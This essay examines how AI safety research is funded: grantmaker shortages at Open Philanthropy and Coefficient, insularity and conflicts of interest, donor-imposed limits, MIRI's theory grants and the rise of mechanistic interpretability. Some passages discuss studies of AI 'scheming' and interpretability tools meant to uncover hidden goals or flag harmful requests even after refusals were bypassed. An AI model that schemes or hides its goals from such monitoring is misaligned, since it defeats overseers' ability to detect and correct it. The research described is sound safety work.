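Favaloro described Open Philanthropy's shortages of grantmakers and excellent projects in response to a complaint that it had perhaps one full-time grantmaker for technical safety. He said such people were hard to hire and that he was building a team to add to the work of Ajeya Cotra, who was already making technical grants.

If grantmakers were scarce, hiring more should have uncovered more good projects, but if good projects were scarce, the new staff should soon have had to settle for worse ones. Mendel reported a year later that the team had tripled in size and roughly tripled its grants, and that the team judged the spread of impact per dollar to be about the same. This suggests a shortage of grantmakers, but the evidence is weak because the people who chose the grants also graded them.

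Mendel spent most of his time getting better proposals written, rather than judging those that arrived. Jason Gross, for example, asked him for $10,000 of computing time for an experiment. After several conversations, Mendel gave Gross and Rajashree Agrawal $1 million to attempt something ambitious in software verification, which means proving mathematically that a program does what it should. They founded a company, Theorem, which won a place at the start-up programme Y Combinator and then raised money at a high valuation. The founders say they would probably not have aimed so high without the grant. This is good evidence that a grantmaker can create a project, but investors' enthusiasm is the kind of visible success that Wentworth thinks funders confuse with progress on safety.

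Mendel conceded in his post that if Coefficient is not funding something a reader wishes it would, there is a good chance that it has not had time to consider the idea or lacks the expertise to tell good proposals from bad. A colleague added that without Mendel the team would have made fewer and less useful grants in interpretability and theory, because the colleague knew those areas much less well. So the number of good theory projects Coefficient could find depended partly on which grantmakers it had. A commenter who had held three calls with Coefficient similarly thought it could fund work on the hard parts of alignment but mostly didn't, because few of its grantmakers understood them in technical detail. The commenter also partly blamed the theorists, saying they are bad at explaining themselves to people with an experimental outlook and usually want money when they try.

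A shortage of staff can also lead funders to favour established organisations. According to a commenter on *Alignment Grantmaking is Funding-Limited Right Now* (2023), Open Philanthropy made 53 AI safety grants in 2022, averaging about $1.3 million, while the Long-Term Future Fund made 135, averaging about $38,000. If a small grant takes nearly as much work as a large one, a well-known laboratory may get $1 million more easily than an unknown individual gets $10,000. An unknown individual with an odd idea and no results would have the most difficulty getting funded.

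By May 2026 Coefficient was still short of staff. Luke Muehlhauser, a senior grantmaker there, wrote in *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* (lukeprog, 2026) that hiring one fewer person usually meant leaving millions of dollars unspent for another year. He added that many critical gaps had attracted no good applications. His team had closed an open call to spend the time finding founders for its own project ideas.

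Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten and has made grants for the Survival and Flourishing Fund, was puzzled by this because he could immediately name five organisations that he thought could each use another $10 million well. Muehlhauser said a good group might still be short of money because it wanted other funders, its extra projects fell below Coefficient's standard, or Coefficient had not had time to look at it again. Another commenter asked why Coefficient did not investigate less thoroughly. Hazell replied that AI safety grantmakers as a whole were already doing so. That should move money faster, but a grantmaker with less time to read a proposal will presumably lean more on reputation and past output.

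### Can specialist funders tell the difference?

Wentworth's argument assumes that funders mostly can't tell a serious attempt at a hard problem from busy work. He had judged funders less harshly seventeen months earlier, in July 2023. Smaller funders were then suddenly running out of money, after years in which grantmakers had complained of too few good people and projects. When a commenter on *Alignment Grantmaking is Funding-Limited Right Now* asked why nobody was requesting public funds, Wentworth replied that he would rather the field had no funding than government funding.

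Part of his reasoning was that politicians who know nothing of the subject will share out money for political reasons or defer to whichever experts seem most respected. In a large field, average researchers decide who is respected, so bad work spreads if they can't recognise it. He compared this with cancer research, where he thought a tenfold funding cut might do patients little harm because so many of the extra projects fail in trials. Those trials eventually expose useless treatments, but alignment has no similar test, so he expected $100 billion of government money to produce a field in which more than 90% of projects were useless and newcomers could not find the rest. He also feared that public money would speed up the development of more powerful AI. He thought the existing private funders could aim at useful work because they had generally understood the problem well enough to notice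 it before it was fashionable.

A commenter who had talked with funders disputed this last point. In this person's experience, most AI safety grants were based on superficial markers and grantmakers rarely went into technical detail, so spreading money widely would probably not do much worse. Universities already support specialised research that politicians don't understand. France has unusually many permanent, publicly funded research posts, and French mathematicians had won 13 of 66 Fields Medals, compared with 15 for the much larger United States. Another participant objected that readers can check a proof, but the mathematics in an alignment paper may be flawless and still have nothing to do with real AI systems.

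That objection is a good one, but it applies to private funders too. If nobody can tell good alignment research from bad, a specialist has little advantage over a ministry, and if specialists can tell, a government could hire them. Wentworth's better argument is that a small field can rely on the judgement of a few people who know the work, but a very large one can't. Coefficient's experience suggests that this kind of judgement is narrow. Its grantmakers are specialists compared with any politician, yet by their own account the team made worse choices in theory and interpretability before it hired someone who knew those areas.

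### Telling a shortage from a bias

A funder who receives few good proposals on hard problems will end up with a similar list of grants to a funder who overlooks them, but the two situations need different remedies. Training and recruitment would help with a shortage of proposals, but if funders are biased, new recruits will learn to propose work on the easier problems that get funded. Counting applications would not show whether the cause was a shortage or bias, because researchers decide what to propose partly by looking at what was funded before, so a bias in 2022 could have caused a shortage in 2025.

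We could learn more from rejected applications. *Some unfun lessons I learned as a junior grantmaker* says that when grantmakers reject a project after serious consideration, it is usually because the applicant seems wrong for it. This suggests a shortage of suitable people, but it could also reflect the bias toward easy problems if applicants seem wrong mainly because they have no finished results. To test this, a funder could remove the names and publication records from a sample of accepted and rejected proposals and show them to researchers from rival schools, including Wentworth's. If even the theorists found little to like among the rejected proposals, the shortage would be real. If reviewers who normally disagree kept favoring the same rejected proposals on hard problems, the funder would have good reason to suspect that its decisions were biased.

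Another test is to compare grants of different lengths. If the need for quick results pushes researchers towards easy problems, those with three years of funding should attempt harder ones than those with six months. A funder could choose grantees as usual and then assign the length of each grant by lottery, which would avoid the problem of comparing people who sought out different funders. The funder would have to decide beforehand how to judge difficulty, and preferably use reviewers who did not know the length of each person's grant.

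In its 2024 benchmarks call, Open Philanthropy asked for one kind of research and received enough of it to dominate the year's technical grants. Its broader 2025 call also gave applicants a list of research areas and project ideas to start from. Coefficient could run a more direct experiment by issuing a call of similar size for attempts at the problems that Wentworth thinks the field avoids, with judges who know those problems and no demand for early results. It may already have some candidates, because the commenter who held the three calls sent it about ten names, many of them people willing to act as regranters alongside their research. A weak response in the first year would prove little, since researchers need time to change subject. If the response was still weak in the third year, it would be much harder to blame the funders.

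## The case that grantmaking was too insular, and the funders' reply

Grantmakers may overlook good proposals because they do not understand the subject, as Coefficient's staff admitted about theory, or because they mostly hear from people they already know. Critics call the second problem insularity, meaning that funders choose people and ideas from a small circle with shared ties, training and assumptions.

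The word "insular" covers four complaints that people often treat as one. Some critics object that funders and grantees are friends, colleagues or couples. Others say that hardly any grantmaker has worked outside effective altruism, that reliance on a single donor makes grantees guess what they are allowed to say, or that much of the research never goes through outside review. Answering one complaint doesn't necessarily answer the others. For example, a funder with strict rules about couples may still depend on one donor.

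Many insiders agree that there is a problem. McLean (2024) interviewed 17 AI safety experts for *Big Picture AI Safety* between March 2023 and February 2024 and asked what big mistakes the field had made. Eight called it too insular. Two wanted more contact with academia, two thought safety researchers had been too quick to dismiss people who work on AI ethics, and two thought the field's computer scientists undervalued other disciplines. Separately, three people found the field too close to the leading AI companies, and four thought too many of its members deferred to a few famous thinkers.

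McLean chose the experts partly for variety and partly because they were easy to reach. Nobody from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), one of the field's oldest research groups, took part, although several interviewees criticised it. Nine people did not raise insularity, but they did not necessarily disagree with the complaint. The interviews make it hard to dismiss the complaint as an outsider's prejudice, but they provide little evidence about grants because most of the remarks about insularity concerned the field as a whole.

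### Friends, partners and grants

In 2023 a user of the Effective Altruism Forum argued that close ties to Open Philanthropy's staff seemed "almost necessary" for a group to get funding for technical alignment research. The user listed organisations that had recently received substantial funding, all in the San Francisco Bay Area, and concluded that applicants had to live there. The user suggested that grantmakers trust the people closest to them because it is hard to tell who will solve alignment. The user blamed the funder's structure and the community's habits, and did not accuse anyone of corruption.

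Open Philanthropy's public records contradict part of this. A commenter listed its technical safety grants of $1 million or more from 2021 and 2022, totaling about $51 million. Redwood Research, in Berkeley, received about $20 million of that, or 40%. But professors at many universities shared $14.4 million, and a researcher at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology received $1.4 million. Nearly a third of the money went to individual academics, and living in the Bay Area can't have been a requirement. The records do not show how many of the professors already knew a grantmaker.

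The same list includes the Alignment Research Center, whose founder is married to a senior AI adviser at Coefficient, as Transformer reported. Yet the centre received only $265,000 from Open Philanthropy in those two years. This counts against the idea that ties reliably bring money, but one organisation is weak evidence, particularly as some groups turn down money to avoid a conflict of interest.

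Transformer, whose main funder is Coefficient, traced similar links around METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models. METR began as a project of the Alignment Research Center. Its founder and several of its researchers came from AI companies, and it has hired former Coefficient and Longview staff. People in the field told Transformer that colleagues generally handled these ties in good faith. But readers of a METR report who don't know the people involved can't check that, so an appearance of conflict can do damage even when nobody has behaved badly.

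Defenders say anyone should expect such ties in a small field. The commenter who listed the grants had spent time in Berkeley, and said people who care about AI safety move there because the others are there, work in the same offices and go to the same parties. Those who have been around longest tend to run research groups or become grantmakers, and some of them become couples. Academics also marry each other often enough to have a name, the "two-body problem", for the difficulty of finding two jobs at one university.

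The comparison with academia is partly fair. But American science agencies bar researchers from reviewing proposals by their partners or recent collaborators, so the comparison supports the funders' case only if they have similar rules and follow them.

A further defence is that knowing applicants personally saves time and reduces mistakes. Alex Altair, who was recruiting for a small research team, told Transformer that he found it much easier to take on someone he knew than to vet a stranger from the internet. A grantmaker who has worked with an applicant may know things that no proposal contains, such as whether the person finishes projects or admits errors. Forcing grantmakers to ignore this information would probably lead to worse grants.

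It also biases grantmakers towards people they know, even without favouritism. Suppose a grantmaker needs five hours to check an acquaintance's proposal and 20 hours to check a stranger's, and the two are equally good on average. A grantmaker who has 100 hours and wants to make as many sound grants as possible will check only acquaintances' proposals. Strangers with famous achievements can avoid this disadvantage, as Tsimerman did with his Fields Medal, but an unknown researcher in a city without a safety community has no reputation or friends to rely on.

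### What conflict-of-interest rules can do

A funder can deal with a grantmaker's close tie to an organisation by requiring the grantmaker to step aside (recusal), disclosing the tie publicly, or refusing to fund the organisation.

Refusing to make grants where there is a conflict of interest is the simplest rule, but probably the one with the greatest drawbacks. The Berkeley commenter pointed out that nearly everyone in some grantmakers' social circles was receiving Open Philanthropy's money, so a strict ban would have stopped those grantmakers from dating almost anyone they knew. The director of Lightcone Infrastructure, the organisation that runs LessWrong, described a less obvious drawback. He believed that the Alignment Research Center and METR had mostly avoided Open Philanthropy's money because of conflicts, and had therefore taken a very large share of what other donors gave. If he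 was right, this left less money for other groups that could not get Open Philanthropy's support. Muehlhauser later said that Open Philanthropy had funded the Alignment Research Center before and would do so again if the center had a use for the money.

Recusal is less of a problem if someone equally competent can take over, but a typical Coefficient grant involves only two people. When only one member of the team understands a subject well, as with Mendel and theory, recusing that person would leave the decision to someone who knows less. The recused person would also still work with the people deciding, who may not want to reject a colleague's partner.

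The 2023 critic proposed that Open Philanthropy publish, for each field, the share of its money that went to organisations whose leaders were, or had once been, in an intimate relationship with one of its grantmakers. Readers could then see whether the problem involved 2% of the money or 40%, without reading about anyone's private life.

Even a figure of 40% would not prove that the relationships had changed any decisions, since friends of grantmakers may run the best organisations. A better test would be to grade accepted and rejected proposals without names, as in the test for a bias towards easy problems, and check whether applicants with personal ties had succeeded more often than strangers with the same grade. A large gap would be evidence of favouritism, though grantmakers' accurate knowledge of their friends might explain some of it. The 2023 thread includes no such comparison, and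 its author showed only that close ties existed and inferred that they had affected decisions.

### Grantmakers trained inside the movement

In June 2025 the director of the Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group in Washington, published a count of AI safety grantmakers' previous jobs. He looked up the staff of Open Philanthropy, Longview, Macroscopic, the Long-Term Future Fund and the Survival and Flourishing Fund on LinkedIn and the funders' websites. He found nobody who had made grants at a foundation outside effective altruism.

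The closest match he found was one person who had spent a decade as chief development officer of a mainstream charity, which is mostly a fundraising job. Three others had worked for a few years as team leaders or front-line staff at ordinary nonprofits, and two had briefly held jobs there that seemed unrelated to grantmaking.

He had a large stake in the subject. All five funders had declined to support his group, which had run out of money and stopped work, and he wanted them to shift spending from research to political advocacy. He had also spent five years running grant competitions for homelessness services, so he was recommending the methods he knew best. These are reasons to check his count, but they don't make it wrong. He sent the text to the five funders a week before publication and said their corrections did not affect his main point.

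The count omits Schmidt Sciences, which is not an effective altruist organisation. It also excludes grantmakers who work on other causes. One of them, at Longview, had spent a decade running nuclear security grants at the Carnegie Corporation, and Longview's AI team could presumably have asked him for advice.

Outside experience might have added a scoring system like the one used in the homelessness competitions. The organisers announced their criteria in advance, independent judges scored each application against a written list, and the organisers then published the scores. A rehousing programme, for example, could earn up to eight points for providing as many homes as it had promised. The director thought such a list made it harder for judges to reward a project just because they liked it, since they would have to write down something they knew to be false.

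By contrast, Open Philanthropy's rejection email gave no scores or benchmarks, though it praised his group's policy ideas and doubted the group's political skill. Open Philanthropy had published general criteria for such grants, including track record and cost-effectiveness, but he could not tell how it had applied them. Longview wrote only that it had more promising options than its donors could fund. At the Long-Term Future Fund, one manager rated each application from −5 to +5, and colleagues could add their own ratings. The fund approved an application if its average rating passed a threshold, which had risen to 2.9. He replied that neither applicants nor the other managers could tell from a single overall rating what it was based on.

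A manager at that fund told him that no functional fund anywhere had formal criteria, which is false. Another grantmaker gave a better answer, that applicants would aim at whatever the funder measured. If a funder scores advocacy groups by the number of meetings they have with congressional staff, the groups will hold many pointless meetings. The director's solution was to score the quality of the meetings too, and to let grantmakers overrule a score if they wrote down why.

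This may work for advocacy or for a training programme. It would be much harder for alignment research, because people would have to agree on what progress looks like before they could award points, and they don't. One fund manager suggested measuring projects in "micro-dooms", each a one-in-a-million reduction in the chance of catastrophe. A project that lowered the risk by 0.01 percentage points would be worth 100. He later decided that such estimates were too hard to get right and that grantmakers mostly had to rely on qualitative guesses. But a grantmaker who can't put a number on a project can still write down what it should achieve by a certain date, and doesn't need experience at a traditional foundation to do so.

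Funders also say, as Favaloro did, that few people can do the job. Muehlhauser says Coefficient often ends a hiring round with too few candidates who meet its standard. He says it keeps that standard high partly because weak staff use up managers' scarce time.

However, Muehlhauser also wrote that general grantmaking jobs often suit people straight out of university. He named four colleagues who had joined his team early in their careers and directed a great deal of money within 18 months. This seems to conflict with the idea that only long-standing insiders can learn the work. If a recent graduate can learn the subject in a year, an experienced grantmaker from a science foundation probably can too. Coefficient's argument that specialists are scarce is stronger, since neither the graduate nor the foundation officer would know enough to judge a difficult proposal in alignment theory.

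### One donor and limits that nobody states

In 2024 Good Ventures, Tuna and Moskovitz's foundation, announced that it would stop funding a handful of smaller causes, which made up less than 5% of its annual grants, and would not normally add new ones. People in the discussion that followed said these causes included the welfare of wild animals and invertebrates, and Open Philanthropy said that Good Ventures did not plan to support research on whether digital minds could deserve moral concern. Berger apologised to grantees for the unpleasant surprise and called such heavy reliance on one funder a structural risk, especially for work on global catastrophes.

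Moskovitz answered critics in the comments. He said that grants used up his limited energy, attention and political influence as well as his money. People held him responsible for whatever his money led to, even indirectly. Open Philanthropy had once made a grant to a group that later supported a controversial district attorney in San Francisco, and many locals blamed Moskovitz, who had not voted for the man. He also said he would explain fewer individual decisions, because each explanation gave people something new to attack. A private donor is entitled to do that, but grantees then have to work out what is off limits by watching who loses funding.

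The harshest critic, the director of Lightcone, argued that Good Ventures had in effect blacklisted certain ideas and associations, so that an organisation linked to them could lose all its support, even for work Good Ventures still valued. He also claimed that Open Philanthropy would not fund AI policy work even slightly right of centre, because Moskovitz was a prominent Democratic donor, and that its staff could not say so openly. He said grantees learned the rules from hints or from shrinking grants. He described some of this as speculation, and his own organisation had lost support. A milder critic thought that people close to Open Philanthropy felt pressure to check with others before saying anything unusual, and that this circle criticised people much more readily for acting than for failing to act.

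Muehlhauser replied to such claims in *lukeprog's Quick takes* (lukeprog, 2024). He wrote that Open Philanthropy turned down the vast majority of opportunities, often because another funder was better placed or his team had other priorities that quarter. Most of the guesses he had heard about particular rejections were wrong, he said. He also wrote that Open Philanthropy advised more than 20 donors besides Good Ventures and in the past year had helped move tens of millions of dollars from them to groups working on catastrophic risks. It had also, he wrote, supported hundreds of people who rejected some basic premise of its work, including people who doubted that AI could cause a global catastrophe.

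Muehlhauser wrote that his team regularly recommended right-of-centre projects to several funders. When a reader asked whether he had deliberately avoided mentioning Good Ventures, he confirmed that it had told his team it was not the right funder for some kinds of right-of-centre advocacy. He said the limits were fuzzy and much narrower than the critic had claimed, and that a shortage of strong proposals, rather than of money, was holding this work back.

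The critic had therefore exaggerated a real limit, which the public learned about because someone asked a precise question. A senior member of staff said that an outside consideration affected grants, so nobody has to infer this from a friendship or a shared office. In October 2025, Good Ventures relaxed some of its limits and became willing to consider work on digital minds and a wider range of right-of-centre policy projects.

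There is much less evidence that the donor's preferences changed decisions about technical safety research. They might have done so indirectly, if researchers who saw other groups lose funding chose less controversial subjects or kept quiet about disagreements. Grant records could not show this, because they don't include proposals that researchers decided not to write.

Funders have some evidence that people speak freely. Muehlhauser posted a colleague's collection of occasions on which Open Philanthropy's staff and grantees had criticised AI companies. He corrected the list, which had mistakenly included two journalists whose publication Open Philanthropy did not fund. In *When should someone who cares a lot about GCRs decide not to work at OP?*, a recent recruit wrote that Muehlhauser had welcomed disagreement since before making the job offer. Both examples fairly answer the claim that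 everyone must follow a party line, but neither shows how many grantees hold back. Disagreeing is also easier for a staff member whose boss encourages it than for a researcher whose salary runs out in six months.

Moskovitz said he did not want this much power. He hoped other large donors would join, and he offered to leave Open Philanthropy's board. The Lightcone director complained that Open Philanthropy had discouraged his attempts to build alternatives, including his work on the Survival and Flourishing Fund, and Moskovitz replied that he was sorry to hear it. Another commenter doubted that these alternatives would have diversified funding much, since Tallinn already wanted to give the money. Coefficient's share of the field's funding is now falling, and if 2026 turns out as expected, rejected applicants will have more funders to turn to than they did in 2024.

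### Research that skips outside review

Many alignment researchers publish first, or only, on LessWrong and a more selective site called the AI Alignment Forum. To join the Forum, a person has to earn existing members' trust by posting good work, and a job in alignment is not enough. David Krueger, an AI professor at the University of Montreal, has asked safety researchers outside universities why they avoid the usual machine learning conferences. They told him they already worked with everyone they wanted to talk to, did not know how to write such papers, and were too busy.

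Transformer reported complaints from specialists in language processing that newcomers to mechanistic interpretability ignored mainstream conferences and reinvented existing methods. If funders of such work don't consult outside reviewers, who could quickly catch the duplication, they may pay for results that somebody else published years earlier.

Weak scrutiny can also let false conclusions spread. In a 2025 paper quoted by Transformer, researchers compared studies of AI "scheming", in which a system secretly pursues its own goals while appearing to cooperate, with studies of language in apes. In the 1970s, several teams taught chimpanzees to sign and reported that the animals were using language. Critics later argued that the researchers had read too much into selected examples, and one team changed its mind after its own recordings showed that the chimpanzee often copied its teachers.

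The 2025 paper warns that research on scheming could go wrong in a similar way. People who worry about dangerous AI may be inclined to see scheming in ambiguous behaviour, and most of the papers reporting scheming came from "a small set of overlapping authors" in one close community. The team took the risk of scheming seriously but wanted more careful evidence for it. The comparison is an argument from resemblance. To show that insularity had caused an error, a critic would need a published result that failed once outsiders added proper controls.

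Funders risk letting the same assumptions guide every stage of a project. For example, a grantmaker who expects AI models to scheme pays a researcher who expects the same, and colleagues who share that expectation then praise the result. None of them has to be dishonest, and they might all be right, but their agreement adds little evidence if they started with the same assumptions.

Researchers have good reasons to avoid formal peer review. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the safety group Apollo Research, told Transformer that even the fastest conferences take about three months, which is a very long time given how fast AI is moving. The reviews are also often poor. Reviewers are unpaid and overworked, and enough of them have given papers to ChatGPT that ICML, a leading machine learning conference, publicly condemned the practice. Mainstream researchers also post papers online before review. Discussions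 on LessWrong can be more detailed than a conference review, and they happen within days.

The funders could add that, according to Krueger, most academics regarded alignment as a fringe subject until quite recently. The Harvard researcher Naomi Saphra compared their suspicion to how people feel when someone tries to recruit them to a religion. A funder who had insisted on mainstream approval in 2016 might have funded almost nothing. This is a strong defence of the early grants, but it applies less to recent ones. Saphra now calls safety a "super, super hot topic" in computer science, and applications to MATS have grown about twentyfold in three years. A grantmaker in 2026 can find qualified outsiders who would take a proposal seriously.

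A funder could also have research checked without waiting for a conference. Before renewing a grant, it could pay a sceptical laboratory to repeat an important experiment the grant had funded, and ask for results within weeks. That would test the finished research, whether or not outside reviewers are better at choosing projects.

### When the donors own shares in the company

Anthropic's founders and staff may soon give enough money to end the field's dependence on Tuna and Moskovitz. Much of it could go to organisations that evaluate Anthropic's models or campaign for laws that would restrict the company. In early 2026, a contributor to the Effective Altruism Forum compared this to a drug company funding the institute that tests its drugs. Even if the drugs work and the scientists are honest, the funding creates a conflict of interest, because the institute would find it harder to report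 that a drug had failed.

Anthropic's employees share colleagues, information and a financial interest in the company, and many may use the same advisers. If most of them sincerely prefer groups that work with AI companies to groups that want to stop those companies, the cooperative groups will grow faster, even if no donor orders it. The contributor conceded that Anthropic's staff disagree among themselves, that some may fund its harshest critics, and that governments and other foundations could reduce the staff's influence. The contributor also did not know what conflict rules Coefficient had, and acknowledged that strong ones might prevent much of this effect.

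The contributor predicts that if the worry is justified, then within five years Anthropic's shares will supply more than 40% of the funding for AI safety nonprofits, and groups that recommend binding limits on AI companies will grow more slowly than the field as a whole. The contributor will accept having been wrong if most funding instead comes from outside the industry and the research leads to binding limits on Anthropic.

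Anthropic's shareholders could pass the 40% threshold. If other donors kept giving just under $2 billion a year, the shareholders would have to give about $1.3 billion a year. The co-founders' pledges alone may be worth more than $100 billion, so a little over 1% of them each year would be enough. A large share would show that the field depends on these donors, but not that their money biases it. Slower growth among groups that criticise the industry would be weak evidence of bias, since those groups might be less effective, or might struggle because donations for lobbying get less favourable tax treatment. It would be stronger evidence if an evaluator published a damaging report on Anthropic and then lost donors who had been satisfied with its earlier work.

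Some of this conflict dates from 2021, when Moskovitz invested in Anthropic. A commenter in the 2023 thread pointed out that Muehlhauser sat on the company's board. Neither connection shows that a grant went to the wrong place, but both men had influence over grants to groups that studied AI companies and might need to criticise Anthropic.

Donors could reduce their leverage over an evaluator by giving it several years' money at once, with no right to take it back. The evaluator could then publish an unwelcome result without risking next month's salaries, although it might still worry about the next gift. In the discussion about Good Ventures, someone suggested a similar endowment for an independent grantmaker. Moskovitz said he had once proposed this himself, but his team had persuaded him that the public would still blame him for whatever the grantmaker funded. Anthropic's donors would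 face the same difficulty if their colleagues held them responsible for funding research that damaged the company.

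## Could the failures have been foreseen? MIRI's theory and mechanistic interpretability

If grantmakers overlooked good research because of whom they knew, they may also have funded research that other people could see was bad. Two programmes are documented well enough to check this. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) tried to build a mathematical theory of rational agents, and Open Philanthropy had experts assess MIRI's papers before deciding how much to give. Mechanistic interpretability grew from a handful of researchers to hundreds in about five years, and then one of its leading teams, at Google DeepMind, publicly lowered its ambitions in late 2025.

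### MIRI's theory of reliable reasoning

MIRI began in 2000 under another name and spent its first years warning about machines that might become more intelligent than humans. In 2013 it turned to technical research. Its programme, Agent Foundations, was motivated by the worry that nobody could say precisely what it would mean for a very capable machine to reason reliably. MIRI hoped that if mathematicians settled that first, engineers would have a firmer basis for their work than trial and error.

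Much of the work dealt with "logical uncertainty", or how confident a reasoner should be about a mathematical claim it hasn't had time to work out. For example, a computer may know the rules of arithmetic but lack the time to find out whether some enormous number is prime. Standard probability theory doesn't cover this case, because it assumes that a reasoner already knows everything that follows from its beliefs. MIRI also studied how a system could reason reliably about computations similar to its own.

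In 2016 Open Philanthropy considered giving MIRI $1.5 million a year for two years, when MIRI's whole budget was about $2 million. The money would have paid for four to six more full-time researchers. Open Philanthropy found MIRI's work especially hard to evaluate, so it set up an extensive review first. MIRI chose five results from the previous 18 months that it considered particularly noteworthy. Four of these had been written up, and two of Open Philanthropy's four technical advisers (Paul Christiano, Jacob Steinhardt, Christopher Olah and Dario Amodei) read each paper. Seven computer science professors and a graduate student wrote external reviews. Daniel Dewey, a programme officer, spent about 100 hours trying to understand how MIRI's agenda might make AI safer, and the staff and advisers then met for a whole day.

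Reviewers inside and outside Open Philanthropy thought the papers "technically nontrivial, but unimpressive", except for one on computer-checked proofs, which its reviewer thought relatively few computer scientists could have written. Open Philanthropy thought the papers together resembled what an intelligent graduate student without a supervisor might produce in one to three years. The sample may have understated what MIRI could do, because Open Philanthropy had asked for work by newer staff to judge what an extra researcher would contribute.

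The advisers also generally did not think that solving MIRI's problems would be crucial for safety. They strongly agreed that the work was especially unlikely to help if transformative AI arrived within 20 years through deep learning, which trains many-layered neural networks on large amounts of data. Ten years later, all the leading AI systems are built with deep learning.

### Why Open Philanthropy paid anyway

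Open Philanthropy turned down the larger grant but gave MIRI $500,000 for one year. MIRI (2016) announced it as the largest grant in its history and planned to double its research team with the help of other donors.

Some of the reasons for the grant had little to do with whether the theory would succeed. Open Philanthropy credited MIRI with writing in depth about the problem of giving machines the right values as early as 2001, when very few others did, and its advisers and staff agreed that MIRI deserved some support for this. It also hoped that MIRI would bring more technical people into the field, valued having some researchers who were unusually pessimistic about standard methods, and wanted to compensate MIRI's senior staff for the time they had spent on the review. Another reason was that MIRI's values were close to Open Philanthropy's own, "particularly with respect to effective altruism".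 Critics of insularity would object to that reason, but it was one of many.

Open Philanthropy also distrusted its own verdict. MIRI had worked on the subject for years while few others did, and hardly anyone was clearly qualified to judge the results. Christiano, who had thought about these questions longest of the four advisers, tended to be the most optimistic. MIRI had predicted in writing that, whether or not it had made progress, the reviewers would probably be unimpressed without much more discussion than they had time for. If so, the poor reviews were weak evidence, because good work would have received them too. But a group doing worthless research could give the same explanation, and Open Philanthropy saw no compelling alternative way to judge the work.

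In 2017 Open Philanthropy changed its mind about the amount and gave MIRI $3.75 million over three years. That was $1.25 million a year, not far below the rate it had refused a year earlier, and more in total than the refused grant. Open Philanthropy (2017) attributed the decision largely to one very positive review of MIRI's work on logical induction, a method for assigning probabilities to mathematical claims before anyone has proved or refuted them. The reviewer was an outstanding machine learning researcher who was interested in safety, and Open Philanthropy had previously found nobody with comparable credentials who was so excited about MIRI's research. It had also made other grants in the field by then, so it worried less that a large one would look like an endorsement. On balance, its advisers' opinions still left it sceptical that the research was valuable, but it was now more confident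 that the work had "a nontrivial chance of turning out to be extremely valuable".

One enthusiastic review is weaker evidence if the funder asked many people. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose a funder gives an unusual programme a 10% chance of being valuable, and an expert would be enthusiastic with probability 30% if it is valuable and 5% if it isn't. If the funder asks one expert, who is enthusiastic, the chance rises from 10% to 40%. If it asks ten experts who judge independently, and exactly one is enthusiastic, the chance falls to about 4%. Open Philanthropy did not rely on the review alone, but it had spent a year or more looking for qualified people who admired MIRI's work, and a long enough search would find such people for almost any work.

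In 2016 the funder had said that renewing the grant after two years would probably require a stronger and easier-to-evaluate case for the research's relevance, impressive results from MIRI's newer work on machine learning, or some other new benefit. The 2017 review mostly addressed doubts about technical quality instead. An outsider could fairly complain that the funder increased the grant before MIRI had met its 2016 conditions. Good Ventures records a further $2.65 million over two years, which brings the total for these three grants to about $6.9 million.

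At the end of 2020 MIRI announced that the research its leaders had been most excited about had largely failed, and that they no longer had enough hope in it to keep it as their main effort. MIRI now mainly tries to persuade governments and the public to stop the race towards superhuman AI. The failed research, begun in 2017 and mostly unpublished, was an attempt to find a basis for safe AI other than present machine learning. Open Philanthropy's reviewers had read a different project, so they can't take credit for predicting this failure exactly, but their worry that deep learning would arrive first applied just as well to the later research.

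People still disagree about the theory. Braun thought it had been a good bet at least at one time, and Wentworth would say that a small group's failure to solve a hard problem is no reason for everyone else to work on easier ones. That may be true, but it doesn't justify the forecast that MIRI's approach would produce something usable in time. On that point the 2016 reviewers look right so far. Open Philanthropy knew the odds were poor and paid for a small chance of a large benefit, as hits-based giving recommends, so a critic of these grants should question how much it paid or how large the benefit would have been, rather than its foresight.

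### The hope of reading a model's goals

Two of Open Philanthropy's four advisers on MIRI later led the rise of mechanistic interpretability. Olah became its best-known researcher, and Amodei became head of Anthropic, which invested heavily in it.

Researchers can see every number in a neural network and every intermediate step of its calculations, but they don't know what the numbers mean, as Neel Nanda, who leads DeepMind's interpretability team, explained to the podcast host Wiblin in July 2025. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) describes the field's aim as understanding these computations to reach practical goals, including more assurance about how AI systems will behave. The most ambitious safety researchers hoped to find out whether a model had a hidden goal even if it behaved perfectly in every test. If this worked, a company could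 remove the parts of the model responsible for deception, or scan a model continuously while people used it.

Researchers had first looked for neurons that each stood for a single concept, such as cats. They mostly found neurons that responded to several apparently unrelated things. The leading explanation was superposition, the idea that a network stores more concepts than it has neurons by representing each concept with a combination of neurons. Neurons 1 and 2 together might mean "cat", while 1 and 3 together mean "chair".

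A sparse autoencoder is a second, smaller AI system meant to undo this mixing. It turns the network's activity at one moment into a much longer list of numbers, nearly all of them zero, and must be able to reconstruct the original activity from that list. Because only a few of the numbers can be nonzero at once, researchers hoped that each number would correspond to one concept. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* was among the papers that raised these hopes in 2023, and the field soon invested more in this method than in any other.

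Astral Codex Ten puts the field's funding at "tens of millions of dollars". Companies did much of the work themselves. Nanda told Wiblin that his team had used 20 petabytes of storage, and about as much computing as it took to train GPT-3, on autoencoders for one family of Google models, Gemma 2. Google paid for that work, while philanthropists had more at stake in the people who chose this research over other safety work, many of them through training programmes such as MATS, where Nanda supervises newcomers.

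### What DeepMind's team found

Nanda's team spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* explains that the team measured progress by how accurately an autoencoder could reconstruct the network's activity with few active entries. The scores improved, but perfect reconstruction, which would have been wonderful, was out of reach, and nobody knew how much the remaining error mattered. Looking back, the team felt it had learned little in the first six months about whether the method would work.

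The team learned more by testing autoencoders on practical tasks. The obvious comparison was with a linear probe, one of the simplest tools available. To build one, a researcher records a network's activity on, say, harmful and harmless requests, finds the direction in which the two sets differ, and measures how far new activity points in that direction. The team predicted that a detector built from an autoencoder's concepts would work better than an ordinary probe on unfamiliar kinds of text, but it generally did not. Autoencoders also did poorly at removing knowledge from a model.

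Probes, by contrast, identified harmful requests with 99.9% accuracy, even when users had bypassed the model's refusals, according to the summary of Nanda's interview with Wiblin. At that rate, a company handling a million harmless requests might still get about 1,000 false alarms. The probes also took little enough computation to run on everything a model does.

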